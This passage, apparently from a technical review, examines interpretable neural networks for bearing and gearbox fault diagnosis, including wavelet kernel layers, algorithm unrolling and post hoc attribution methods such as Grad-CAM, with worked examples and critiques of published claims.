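Chen, Wang and colleagues tried three complex kernels. The simplest, the short-time trigonometric function (STTF), is a wave of adjustable frequency in an envelope of constant width. The chirplet adds a parameter α that makes the frequency rise or fall steadily along the kernel. In the Morlet version, one scale parameter stretches both the wave and the envelope. The kernel lengths depend on the number of channels, *N_c*. The table gives them for 64 channels, with frequencies converted to a sampling rate of 12,000 samples per second.

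| Kernel | Training adjusts | Centre of the band | Width of the band | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STTF | frequency *f*, from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 6,000 Hz | constant | 127 samples |
| Chirplet | frequency *f* and sweep α, with \|α\| below 0.1/*N_c* | 0 to 6,000 Hz | grows with the sweep, which can reach nearly 1,200 Hz either side of the centre | 127 samples |
| Morlet | scale *s*, from 0.4 to 10 | 6,000 down to 240 Hz | shrinks as *s* grows | 1,261 samples |

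The Morlet row contradicts the paper's statement that a larger scale gives "higher center frequency and wider bandwidth", but it agrees with the paper's formula. The formula evaluates a wave of frequency *f*₀ = 0.2 cycles per sample at *n*/*s* instead of *n*, which makes the frequency *f*₀/*s*. At *s* = 0.4 this is 0.5, the highest frequency that sampled data can represent, and at *s* = 10 it is 0.02. A larger *s* also lengthens the envelope, which narrows the band. The limits on *s* make sense only on this reading, since a scale below 0.4 would put the centre frequency above 0.5. The statement would be true of 1/*s*. Anyone who relied on the paper's statement when inspecting a trained network would mistake the low-frequency kernels for the high-frequency ones.

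With 64 channels, the Morlet kernel has more samples than the 1,024-point windows it filters, because its designers wanted room for the most stretched wavelets.

Adding channels to STTF gives the network more filters and also makes each one more selective, because the width of the envelope depends on the number of channels. For signals sampled 12,000 times a second, each band is about 1,080 Hz wide at half height with eight channels. Eight bands spread evenly over 6,000 Hz would be 750 Hz apart, so neighbouring bands would overlap and leave no gaps. With 64 channels, each band is only about 135 Hz wide.

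Designers continue to vary the kernel. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) starts with Morlet kernels whose scale and centre frequency are trained separately, where WaveletKernelNet uses one number for both. *Optimized S-transform embedded time–frequency interpretable neural network for aero-engine fault diagnosis* (Ying, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian window shaped by a function of frequency with two adjustable parameters. Ámon and colleagues go furthest and let training reshape the mother wavelet, with as many parameters as the designer wants, because a single fixed shape may suit the signal badly. Each added parameter may improve the fit, but it also reduces what anyone can know about the kernel before seeing the trained result.

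### The averaged frequency response

A trained layer may have dozens of kernels, and an engineer needs some way to read them together. Chen, Wang and colleagues compute the frequency response of each channel's kernel, discard its phase, and average over the channels:

$$H(f)=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\left|\sum_n w_i[n]\,e^{-2\pi i f n/f_s}\right|$$

For TFN, *w_i* is the complex kernel. The averaged response is the summed response that Ravanelli and Bengio used for speech, divided by *N_c*. Chen, Wang and colleagues offer it as the explanation of the network's decisions. They argue that the backbone receives data only from the first layer, so it can use only the frequencies that layer lets through. Peaks in the averaged response should therefore mark the frequencies the network relies on.

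They tested this by checking whether the peaks fall at the frequencies where the recordings have most of their vibration. For the CWRU bearings, they marked four strong bands in the spectrum and trained several networks on the recordings made at 12,000 samples a second. The STTF version developed peaks in all four bands and two more elsewhere, while the chirplet version had peaks only in the four bands. The Morlet version hardly changed during training and had one faint peak, and the ordinary first layers strengthened in only one band. Results from a planetary gearbox and an aerospace bearing were similar. The STTF and chirplet kernels covered all five strong bands in each, and STTF again had peaks outside them.

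The match shows that training moves the kernels towards frequency bands with strong vibration. The averaged response may still not explain a particular diagnosis, because a band can be strong without helping to tell one fault from another.

The curve needs careful reading even as a description of the layer. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the chirplet version has no stray peaks because, when a kernel's band contains nothing useful, training widens it to take in more frequencies. Such a kernel still passes the frequencies around it but adds a low plateau to the average instead of a peak, so a clean curve can hide filters that extract nothing useful. The average also counts every channel equally, although the backbone may use only some of them. To make the curves legible, the researchers used eight channels for this analysis, while their most accurate networks had 64 or 128.

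For an engineer, the more serious gap is that the averaged response curve shows only carrier frequencies. Suppose a TFN kernel centres on a 3,900 Hz resonance and traces its envelope, which rises 107.55 times a second because of an outer-race defect. The curve will have a peak near 3,900 Hz but nothing at 107.55 Hz, the frequency that identifies the outer race as the faulty part. The envelope passes that 107.55 Hz modulation to the backbone, whose kernels have no prescribed form.

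### How much of the network has a known form

Li, Zhao and colleagues publish the size of every layer in their network, which shows how much of it is constrained. In the ordinary version, the first layer has 100 kernels, each with 16 weights and one constant, for a total of 1,700 parameters. In the wavelet version, it has 200 parameters, made up of 100 scales and 100 shifts.

| Part of the network | Ordinary network | WaveletKernelNet |
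|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,700 | 200 |
| Second and third convolutional layers | 3,502 | 3,502 |
| Three fully connected layers | 41,599 | 41,599 |
| Total | 46,801 | 45,301 |

The first layer has 88 per cent fewer parameters, and the whole network has about 3 per cent fewer. Of the network's remaining parameters, 0.4 per cent have a physical definition, and half of those are shifts, which do little more than delay the output.

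Such percentages understate the layer's influence, because every vibration sample passes through it and the backbone cannot recover a frequency that all the kernels have removed. But 100 overlapping filters can together cover most of the spectrum, in which case the layer removes very little. The choice among faults depends on the other 45,101 parameters, which training sets as freely as in the ordinary network.

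TFN constrains an even smaller share of its trainable parameters. Chen, Wang and colleagues put their layer in front of a complete convolutional network instead of replacing its first layer. With 64 STTF channels, the added layer has 64 trainable parameters, one frequency per channel. The network behind it has about 197,000, counted from its published layer sizes for the ten CWRU classes.

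## Constraining more of the network than its first layer

A wavelet layer shows an engineer which frequencies enter the network, but the later layers that turn them into a diagnosis remain as hard to read as before. Chen, Yuan and colleagues, who favour built-in designs, acknowledge in their survey that a network with a physical kernel only in its first layer, such as WaveletKernelNet, "still cannot explain the whole network". Several groups have therefore extended the constraint by prescribing the form of deeper kernels, copying a known algorithm layer by layer, or making the final decision readable.

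### Stacked filters that keep their meaning

Wavelet packet decomposition is an older technique whose deeper filters stay readable, unlike those of an ordinary convolutional network. Two kernels, a low-pass *h* and a high-pass *g*, first split the spectrum in half. Each half needs only half as many samples, so the procedure, known as Mallat's algorithm, drops every second sample. It then splits both halves again in the same way.

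At 12,000 samples a second, the first level gives bands of 0–3,000 and 3,000–6,000 Hz, the second gives four bands of 1,500 Hz, and the third gives eight of 750 Hz. The 3,900 Hz resonance from the earlier example falls in the 3,750–4,500 Hz band. An ordinary wavelet transform splits only the lower half at each level, so it would leave this resonance in the broad 3,000–6,000 Hz band.

The two kernels depend on each other. For the split to lose nothing, an orthogonal pair of even length *K* must satisfy

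$$\sum_n h[n]\,h[n-2k]=\begin{cases}1 & k=0\\ 0 & k\neq 0\end{cases}\qquad g[n]=(-1)^n\,h[K-1-n]$$

The shortest such pair is (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Applied to the samples 4 and 2, it gives 4.24 and 1.41. Dividing the sum and difference of these numbers by √2 recovers 4 and 2.

*WPConvNet* (2024) applies this scheme to a convolutional network for bearing faults. It constrains the kernels so that every convolutional layer is a learnable discrete wavelet transform, and it stacks the layers as Mallat's algorithm does. Without any nonlinear step between them, three stacked kernels would act as a single filter with the response

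$$H(f)=H_1(f)\,H_2(2f)\,H_3(4f)$$

where *f* is a fraction of the original sampling rate. The factors 2 and 4 appear because dropping every second sample doubles each frequency relative to the new sampling rate. An engineer could therefore work out in hertz what a third-layer channel passes.

WPConvNet does have a nonlinear step, a soft threshold, which sets small values to zero and moves all others towards zero by the same amount θ:

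$$S_\theta(a)=\mathrm{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\theta,\,0)$$

The network learns θ by estimating the standard deviation of the noise. A classical rule for wavelet denoising shows how such an estimate can work. Suppose that of five coefficients, 0.3, −0.2, 2.5, −0.4 and 0.1, only the third comes from an impact. Their median size is 0.3, and dividing it by 0.6745 gives a noise estimate of 0.44. The rule multiplies this estimate by √(2 ln 5), or 1.79, to get a threshold of 0.80. Four coefficients become zero, and the impact shrinks to 1.70. The estimate is robust because one large impact hardly changes the median.

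The threshold makes the product of responses only approximate, but a ReLU would make it less accurate. A soft threshold treats positive and negative values alike, so vibration in a narrow band stays around its carrier frequency, with some distortion at odd multiples of that frequency. A ReLU also adds a low-frequency component, from which an ordinary network can recover the envelope. A cascade of wavelets and soft thresholds sorts carriers into finer bands and leaves the envelope for a later layer to extract.

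WPConvNet was more robust to noise than other models in tests on two bearing datasets, and its designers report that it was also more interpretable. The claim about interpretability is hard to assess because, as Chen, Yuan and colleagues point out, the field has no agreed way to measure it.

### DeSpaWN: a decomposition that can be run backwards

*Fully Learnable Deep Wavelet Transform for Unsupervised Monitoring of High-Frequency Time Series* (2021) introduced a similar network called DeSpaWN. It splits a signal into wavelet coefficients, removes the small ones and rebuilds the signal from the rest. Each level uses four kernels, two for splitting and two for rebuilding, but training adjusts only one, which determines the other three. The network also learns a hard threshold, which leaves large coefficients unchanged, so the impact in the example above would stay at 2.5.

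A level has about ten trainable parameters, so a ten-level network has about 100, compared with the 45,301 of WaveletKernelNet. All of them can be interpreted, since the kernels show how each level divides the spectrum and the thresholds show how large a coefficient must be at that level to be kept. The network did worse when the researchers let training adjust the four kernels separately, so the constraint helped, at least on the sound recordings they used.

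DeSpaWN is so readable partly because it makes no diagnosis. To detect anomalies, the researchers passed its output to a separate one-class classifier, a model that learns what normal data look like and flags data that differ. To understand why the system raised an alarm, an engineer still has to interpret that classifier.

Reconstruction error can signal a fault only if an autoencoder trained on healthy machines rebuilds faulty signals badly, but wavelet transforms can rebuild any signal perfectly. *M-band wavelet network for machine anomaly detection from a frequency perspective* identifies this conflict and uses a learnable division into frequency bands instead. *Learnable Wavelet Packet Transform for Data-Adapted Spectrograms* (2022) stays closer to DeSpaWN but also splits the high-frequency bands, so an engineer can read its output as a spectrogram.

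### Newer wavelet networks and their own tests

Later designs add trainable parts around the wavelets. *Physically Interpretable Wavelet-Guided Networks With Dynamic Frequency Decomposition* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates frequencies deep inside the network, using a method modelled on the discrete wavelet transform. *AHWCN* (2025) splits the signal with a hierarchical wavelet layer, then weights moments and frequencies with an attention module. It combines these weights with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. The network reached 98.33 and 98.24 per cent accuracy on two datasets.

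The AHWCN paper reports that the network locates fault pulses in time and characteristic fault frequencies in the spectrum. Locating those frequencies would go beyond TFN's averaged response, which shows only carriers. However, this second result depends on learned attention weights, and a wavelet layer does not guarantee that they reflect what the classifier uses.

*Multilayer Structured Wavelet Kernel Network* examines its wavelet blocks and finds that they capture, in order, global trends, rhythmic textures, transient modulations and fine impulses. This agrees with wavelet theory, but a wavelet hierarchy sorts signals by scale even before training. Comparing the network before and after training would show how much training contributes to this order.

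Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Mechanical Fault Diagnosis Method Based on Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transform*, did make a before-and-after comparison. Their network, DTCWT-CNN, has paired cosine and sine Morlet kernels of 15 samples, a trainable weight for each frequency band, and a learned soft threshold. All of this sits in front of an ordinary convolutional network, so the design enriches the first layer but does not constrain the later ones. It also loosens the constraint on the kernels, because each channel *c* uses

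$$\psi_c(t)=\psi(t)+\lambda P_c(t)$$

where ψ is the Morlet wavelet, *P_c* is a learned correction and λ is a learned scale. With a large enough correction, the kernel is no longer a Morlet wavelet.

To test interpretability, Liu and colleagues combined the frequency responses of all channels and found that training moved the peak from 3.32 to 8.06 kHz. They then used a kurtogram, a standard tool for finding the band in which a signal is most impulsive, to get a reference band for each machine condition. They concluded that 8.06 kHz lies within these bands, but this is inconsistent with the band centres and widths they reported.

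| Condition | Centre | Width | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8.75 kHz | 0.83 kHz | 8.33–9.17 kHz |
| Inner-race fault | 6.25 kHz | 2.5 kHz | 5.00–7.50 kHz |
| Outer-race fault | 9.17 kHz | 1.67 kHz | 8.33–10.00 kHz |
| Rolling-element fault | 6.88 kHz | 1.25 kHz | 6.25–7.50 kHz |

The peak falls in the gap between 7.50 and 8.33 kHz. The kernels may still pass the neighbouring bands, because 15-sample filters are broad, but the test does not show that training tuned the network to fault frequencies.

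The network classified well even though the published explanation of its success is wrong. Its average accuracy was 99 per cent on the CWRU and Paderborn bearings and 98 per cent on locomotive bearings from a railway test bench in Nanchang. With added noise about three times as powerful as the locomotive signal, its accuracy was 61.9 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for the ordinary network.

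### Turning an algorithm into layers

Wavelet networks prescribe the filters. Algorithm unrolling instead prescribes the sequence of calculations, which it takes from a method that engineers already understand. For fault diagnosis that method is usually sparse coding, which describes a signal as the sum of a few waveforms from a large collection. The collection is called the dictionary *D*, its waveforms are atoms, and the code *z* lists how much of each atom the signal *x* contains. Sparse coding looks for the code that minimises

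$$\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. This suits the signal from a damaged bearing, since a few atoms should be enough to represent a short train of impacts.

The iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the problem by repeating one step:

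$$z^{(l+1)}=S_{\lambda/\mu}\!\left(z^{(l)}+\tfrac1\mu D^{\mathsf T}\big(x-Dz^{(l)}\big)\right)$$

The difference *x* − *Dz* is the part of the signal that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by *D*ᵀ measures how well each atom matches that remainder, and the algorithm uses the result to raise or lower the coefficients in a gradient step whose size is controlled by μ. The soft threshold then shrinks every coefficient.

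Suppose the dictionary has two atoms of unit length that overlap, with an inner product of 0.6, and the signal is exactly the first atom. With μ = 2, λ = 0.2 and a code that starts at zero, the gradient step gives (0.5, 0.3), and shrinkage by 0.1 leaves (0.4, 0.2). The second atom has a nonzero coefficient only because it overlaps the first. In the next pass, the first atom already accounts for part of the signal, and the code becomes (0.54, 0.18). By the seventh pass, the second coefficient is zero. The first settles at 0.8 instead of its true value of 1 because the penalty also shrinks coefficients that stay nonzero.

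Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, explain how such an iteration becomes a network layer. Collecting the terms gives

$$z^{(l+1)}=S_\theta\big(W_t\,z^{(l)}+W_e\,x\big),\qquad W_t=I-\tfrac1\mu D^{\mathsf T}D,\quad W_e=\tfrac1\mu D^{\mathsf T}$$

with θ = λ/μ. This is a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function, as in any neural network. Ten iterations make ten layers, and training can adjust the matrices and the threshold. Gregor and LeCun introduced the technique in 2010 to save time, and their trained network reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of ISTA.

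Training can also weaken the interpretation. In the algorithm, both matrices come from one dictionary. If training adjusts them separately, there may be no dictionary that produces both, in which case the layer no longer performs a step of sparse coding. Monga and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage because it lets the network represent more. They also cite theoretical work in which the best matrices become linked again in the limit.

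According to Chen, Yuan and colleagues, work on LGSC-Net, another unrolled network, showed that a soft threshold restricted to non-negative values is the same function as a ReLU with a bias term. If the code starts at zero, an ordinary convolutional layer can therefore compute the first step of non-negative sparse coding, ReLU(*D*ᵀ*x*/μ − θ). This means the form of the layer alone cannot make a network interpretable; the atoms also have to be recognisable, and the code has to describe the signal.

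### What the learned dictionary shows

*Interpretable Neural Network via Algorithm Unrolling for Mechanical Fault Diagnosis* (An et al., 2022) applies unrolling to bearings and gears. Its model, NISTA-Net, uses several layers of sparse coding, in which each dictionary after the first describes the code produced with the previous one. Multiplying the dictionaries together turns a deep atom back into a vibration waveform, so an engineer can check whether it looks like a decaying impact.

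An and colleagues claim that their network is transparent because users know where its architecture came from and can use a visualization method to check whether it has learned meaningful features. In simulations and two experiments, they found that it extracted the fault features of the bearings and gears and classified better than the networks they compared it with. The visualization is stronger evidence of transparency than the derivation, because a network that had learned useless atoms would have the same derivation. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), which cites this work, states that an unrolled network learns interpretable atoms when the atoms are physically relevant to the application.

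It is also possible to trace atoms to the training data. *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (2021) proves that, once the codes have converged, the learned dictionary satisfies

$$\tilde D = X\,(\tilde Z^{\mathsf T}\tilde Z+\omega I)^{-1}\tilde Z^{\mathsf T}$$

where the columns of *X* are the training signals, the columns of *Z̃* are their codes, and ω is a regularization constant. Each atom is thus a weighted sum of training signals, and the weights show which signals shaped it most. For a bearing, that could reveal an atom that came mainly from one recording. The result applies to networks that learn to reconstruct their input, however, and a classifier trained on fault labels has a different goal.

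Some recent designs try to keep the dictionary physically meaningful during training. *Unrolled sparse coding via lifting wavelet for interpretable intelligent fault diagnosis* adds loss terms that keep the dictionary's atoms in wavelet form. *OW-NISTA* (Zhao, Wang and Zhao, 2024) combines unrolling with Mallat's algorithm. *A novel interpretable physics-informed adaptive algorithm unrolling network* (Xiao, 2026) uses SincNet's band-pass kernels with a separate adaptive threshold for each band. It also adds a transformer module to merge features from different stages, but this module is harder to interpret than the rest of the network.

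*Algorithm Unrolling Network With Learnable Sparse Regularization for Interpretable Mechanical Anomaly Detection* goes further in that direction and replaces the fixed penalties on the code and dictionary with two trained subnetworks. To interpret the result, the paper rebuilds the signal from one atom at a time, which it calls post hoc interpretability. The label fits because the architecture supplies the atoms, but someone has to inspect them after training.

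### Physical features and a simple final step

Even when the dictionary is readable, the classification still needs explaining. One remedy is to calculate physical quantities first and make the final step simple. Chen, Yuan and colleagues describe a design by Sadoughi and Hu that puts spectral kurtosis, envelope analysis and a Fourier transform in front of a convolutional network, with a kernel based on the shaft speed and the bearing's characteristic fault frequencies. Unlike the wavelet layers, this design builds in the modulation frequency, but an ordinary network still makes the decision.

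Wang and colleagues simplify the decision as well in *Fully interpretable neural network for locating resonance frequency bands for machine condition monitoring* (2022). The survey describes their model as an extreme learning machine that uses the squared envelope and the Fourier transform. An extreme learning machine trains only its output weights, normally in one linear calculation. If those weights apply to physical quantities, an engineer can interpret a large weight, for example as marking a frequency band that changes when the machine degrades.

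The phrase "fully interpretable" therefore applies to a narrower task than the other networks perform. Locating a resonance band is the first step of envelope analysis, but an engineer still needs the impact rate to identify the damaged part.

### A classifier that can be written as a rule

*Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) makes the whole classifier readable by using signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the signal stays above 0.3 throughout this interval" or "it falls below 0.1 at least once". One layer compares the input with learned limits, the next checks whether each comparison holds throughout an interval or at least once in it, and the last two combine the results with "and" and "or".

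Training cannot gradually adjust the true-or-false outputs of ordinary logic, so each neuron outputs a margin, which is positive if its rule holds and negative if it fails. With all weights set to one, two conditions that hold by margins of 0.2 and 0.05 give an "and" output of √(1.2 × 1.05) − 1, or about 0.12. If the second condition instead fails by 0.1, the output is the average of the negative parts, 0 and −0.1, which is −0.05. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that the sign of the whole network's output also shows whether its overall rule holds. Their printed rules can therefore leave out the weights, which change only the size of the margin.

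They trained a separate network for each condition of a bearing, using windows of 1,024 points recorded at 12,000 samples a second. Preprocessing split each window into four frequency bands and reduced it to 128 values arranged by frequency. The networks learned these rules:

| Condition | Rule | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-race fault | at least 0.05 throughout positions 58–66\*, below 0.3 throughout 14–31, and below 0.04 throughout 45–52 | 0% |
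| Outer-race fault | below 0.1 somewhere in 60–68, at least 0.08 somewhere in 44–50, and below 0.3 throughout 18–30\* | 4.5% |
| Rolling-element fault | below 0.1 throughout 20–25\*, and at least 0.3 throughout 65–72 | 4.5% |
| Healthy | at least 0.4 throughout 15–25\*, or at least 0.12 throughout 0–5 | 0% |

\* The interval may shift upwards by as many as five positions.

Anyone can apply these rules by hand, which is not possible with the wavelet or unrolled classifiers. The rules also make the classes easy to compare. Healthy bearings have high values around positions 15 to 25, where all three faults have low values, and the inner- and outer-race rules differ most clearly around positions 45 to 50.

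The rules are less exact than they look in the table, which gives one fixed interval. A small encoder inside each interval neuron calculates the interval from the input, so it could vary from one window to another. The rules' physical meaning is also uncertain. Chen, Lu and colleagues interpret high values as energy from impacts, but the input is a second temporal moment, which normally describes how energy is spread over time, not how much there is.

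The positions matter even more for a diagnosis. If the four bands fill the 128 positions equally and in order of frequency, each position covers about 47 Hz. The ball-pass frequencies of the CWRU bearing at 30 turns a second, 107.55 and 162.45 Hz, would then fall at positions 2 and 3, which none of the three fault rules uses. Positions 45 to 50, which separate inner-race from outer-race faults, would lie above 2 kHz, in the range of carrier frequencies. On that reading, the rules show that the network distinguishes the two faults by the test rig's resonances, so an engineer would have good reason to test the rules on a second machine before relying on them.

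## The case for explaining an ordinary network after training

All the designs described so far fix part of the network's form before training. Chen and colleagues argue for leaving the form free, so that designers can choose whichever architecture suits the task. Explaining a network after training does not change its weights, so it diagnoses exactly as well as before. Designers can also use the same tool to explain many different networks. Chen and colleagues believe that built-in constraints limit how far a network can be improved, even when its published accuracy is high.

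Explaining a network after training does not, by construction, change its accuracy, but an unconstrained network may still be less accurate than a constrained one. Only some explanation tools work on any network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) distinguishes model-agnostic methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, from model-specific ones, which use its internal structure. SHAP is model-agnostic. Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers and access to their gradients, so an engineer cannot apply it to a supplier's product without access to the network's internals.

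Maged and colleagues attribute the popularity of post hoc methods in fault detection to a preference for performance over interpretability. *Research on Interpretability of Deep Learning for Intelligent Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery* (Chen, 2025) gives a more practical reason. Explanation is usually added to an existing diagnostic system, and users cannot always change the network.

### One thesis, both approaches

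Qian Chen wrote that thesis, is the first author of the *CS-SHAP* paper, and led the work on TFN, the built-in design whose first layer traces the envelopes of learned frequency bands. In the thesis, Chen treats the two approaches as answering different questions. A time-frequency first layer shows which bands the network emphasises. A prototype layer at the other end of the network shows how it separates the classes. This layer learns typical examples of each condition and assigns a new sample to the nearest one. In one test, a healthy gearbox sample lay 0.07 from the healthy prototype and at least 25 from the others. Post hoc attribution shows which parts of a particular input influenced the result.

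In Chen's flowchart, people who can help design the network choose the first layer, the prototype layer or both. They can also run attribution after training, which is the only option for people who receive a finished network.

The thesis tests these methods on a 300-kilowatt planetary gear system, and the results count against the claim that constraints hurt performance. With noise as strong as the signal and five training samples per class, a joint network with both special layers reached about 45, 65 and 75 per cent accuracy on three backbones. The ordinary backbones scored below 20 per cent in one case and near 40 in the other two. But the joint network also receives the signal's spectrum as a second input and learns to reconstruct it, so the gain may not come from the constraints.

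Chen found that after training, the joint network's first layer mainly passed two, five and eight times the gear-mesh frequency (the rate at which gear teeth engage, about 1,030 Hz here). A faster approximation of SHAP assigned most of the importance to the same three frequencies, and Chen takes this agreement as support for both methods.

The agreement is encouraging but loose. The response curves came from a network trained on noisy data, and the attributions from one trained on clean data. For the healthy gearbox, the attribution was also high at one and nine times the mesh frequency, which the first layer did not emphasise. Those frequencies could still affect the diagnosis because the spectrum enters the joint network by a second path, so the first layer's response does not limit what the classifier can use.

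### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM for images in 2017. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels keep the order of the input but respond to features that help classification. *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (Brito, Susto and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for a one-dimensional network. The software runs the signal forward to obtain the class scores, sets the gradient to 1 for the class of interest and 0 for the others, and then propagates it back to the layer's channels.

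Write *z_c* for the score of class *c*, and *A_k*[*t*] for the output of channel *k* at position *t*, with *T* positions in all. The map is

$$\alpha_k=\frac1T\sum_{t}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k[t]},\qquad M_c[t]=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A_k[t]\Big)$$

The weight α is the channel's average gradient, which measures how much the class score rises when the channel's output rises.

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. Channel 1 outputs (0, 2, 0, 1) and has an average gradient of 0.5. Channel 2 outputs (1, 1, 3, 0) and has an average gradient of −0.2. The weighted sums are −0.2, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, and the ReLU turns them into a map of (0, 0.8, 0, 0.5). The software stretches these four values over the whole window. At the third position, channel 2 is strong evidence against the class, but the map is zero there, as it would be if neither channel had responded.

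Many fault-diagnosis researchers first applied Grad-CAM to images made from vibration signals. Wu and colleagues (2021), whose work Chen describes, converted hydro-turbine vibration into time-frequency images with a short-time Fourier transform and used the Grad-CAM heat map to locate a bearing's fault frequencies. *A CNN-based explainable fault diagnosis model for gearboxes in rotating machinery* applies Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients at different positions separately instead of averaging them equally, to time-frequency images of gearbox vibration.

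When the input is a spectrogram, the heat map has a frequency axis. But the designer has to choose how to transform the signal into an image before training, so the network no longer learns directly from the raw signal. Chen also doubts that tools made for photographs work as well on spectrograms, which people find harder to interpret.

Brito and colleagues kept a one-dimensional network but fed it spectra, because vibration analysts usually look for faults in spectra. Each position highlighted by the explanation is therefore a frequency. They trained the network on synthetic faults, made by adding fault patterns to a real recording from the machine under study, and tested it on real rotor, bearing and gear faults. An explanation is especially useful here because it can help reveal whether the network has learned a peculiarity of the synthetic signals, as it might. According to the researchers,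 the network learned features that experts use and applied them to the real faults.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM measures how a score would change if a channel's output changed. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the score itself. It starts with the score of one class and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. If neuron *i* has output *a_i* and connects to neuron *j* in the next layer with weight *w_ij*, a common form of the rule is

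$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{s_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}\,R_j,\qquad s_j=\sum_h a_h w_{hj}$$

where *R* is relevance and ε is a small positive constant. With ε at zero and no bias terms, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the class score.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 10 receives outputs of 2 and 1 through weights of 2 and 1. The contributions are 4 and 1, so the inputs get relevances of 8 and 2. If the second weight is −3 instead, the contributions are 4 and −3, which sum to only 1, and the relevances become 40 and −30. Contributions that nearly cancel can therefore produce very large relevances of opposite sign. Setting ε to 1 halves these relevances to 20 and −15, but they then sum to 5, so half of the original relevance is lost.

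Chen reports that Grezmak and colleagues applied the method to an induction motor. They used a continuous wavelet transform to turn vibration into time-frequency images, trained a convolutional network on them, and passed the relevance back to the image. The network's decisions depended mainly on particular frequency bands. An engineer can compare these bands with the machine's known resonances. TFN's averaged response allows a similar comparison, but it describes the whole layer, while relevance describes one decision.

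### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient can miss an important input. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs but never outputs more than 1, so that *F* = min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1). With inputs of 2 and 0.5 the neuron is saturated, so a small change in either leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are zero, although the output depends entirely on these inputs.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with such cases. The method chooses a reference input *x*′, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line from it to the actual input, collecting gradients on the way:

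$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the sum of the inputs grows from 0 to 2.5 and reaches 1 at α = 0.4. Both gradients are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the attributions are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. They add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the reference. These attributions depend on the reference, and an all-zero vibration signal represents a silent machine, which may not appear in the training data.

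Chen describes a bearing study in which a group led by another Li calculated integrated gradients for each sample and took the Fourier transform of the scores. This turned scores over time into spectra that a bearing specialist could read. The spectra pointed to the characteristic frequencies of the outer and inner races and helped explain some wrong diagnoses.

The Fourier step can mislead, however. If a network recognises an outer-race fault only by its 3,900 Hz ringing, the scores still rise and fall 107.55 times a second, because every impact sets off the ringing. Their spectrum can then have a peak at 107.55 Hz, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the network had measured the interval between impacts. Telling the two cases apart requires a test that changes one frequency and leaves the other alone.

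### Why maps over time disappoint

Anyone can check a heat map on a photograph of a dog by seeing whether the highlighted patch covers the dog. A vibration window starts at an arbitrary moment, so an engineer learns little from a highlighted stretch between 12 and 15 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues point out that attributions over time often capture only when the impulses occur, and that noise easily disturbs the time-domain signal. In the thesis, Chen adds that gradient-based maps often differ between samples of the same class and can highlight irrelevant regions.

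Maps from deep layers are also coarse. *Study on the Interpretability of One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the layer sizes needed to calculate how coarse. Its largest network takes 20,000 points recorded at 25,600 samples a second, or 0.78 seconds of vibration. The network has six convolutional layers with kernels of 20 weights. Max-pooling keeps one value in 20 after the first layer and one in two after each later layer. An outer-race fault in the test bearing produces 61.03 impacts a second, or one every 16.4 milliseconds.

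| Convolutional layer | Positions | Spacing | Signal behind each position | Impacts in that stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,981 | 0.04 ms | 0.8 ms | at most 1 |
| 2 | 980 | 0.8 ms | 16 ms | 1 |
| 3 | 471 | 1.6 ms | 47 ms | 3 |
| 4 | 216 | 3.1 ms | 108 ms | 7 |
| 5 | 89 | 6.3 ms | 230 ms | 14 |
| 6 | 25 | 12.5 ms | 473 ms | 29 |

A Grad-CAM map from the sixth layer would have 25 values, spaced 12.5 milliseconds apart. Showing a separate peak for each impact requires at least two values per interval between impacts, and this map would have only 1.3. Each value would also depend on a stretch of signal that covers more than half of the window and contains about 29 impacts. Stretching the map to 20,000 points would produce a smooth curve with no added detail. Wang and colleagues use one channel per layer, but more channels would not change the spacing.

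Time maps work better with shallow networks and cleaner signals. Miettinen and colleagues, whom Chen cites, used Grad-CAM with torsional vibration, which has a higher signal-to-noise ratio, and found that the dominant low-frequency components influenced the diagnosis most. Even then, the engineer has to work out which frequency a highlighted stretch of the map contains.

### Finer maps and maps of frequency

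One fix is to use earlier layers as well as the last. Early layers preserve timing, as the table shows, while late layers are more closely tied to the fault classes. *Multilayer Grad-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) computes a map at each layer and adds the maps together. According to Chen, each map's weight depends on the correlation between the layer's outputs and the gradients that flow back to it. The researchers then transformed the combined map into a spectrum. Wang and colleagues report that the method highlighted periodic impulses in the time domain and fault frequencies in the spectrum.

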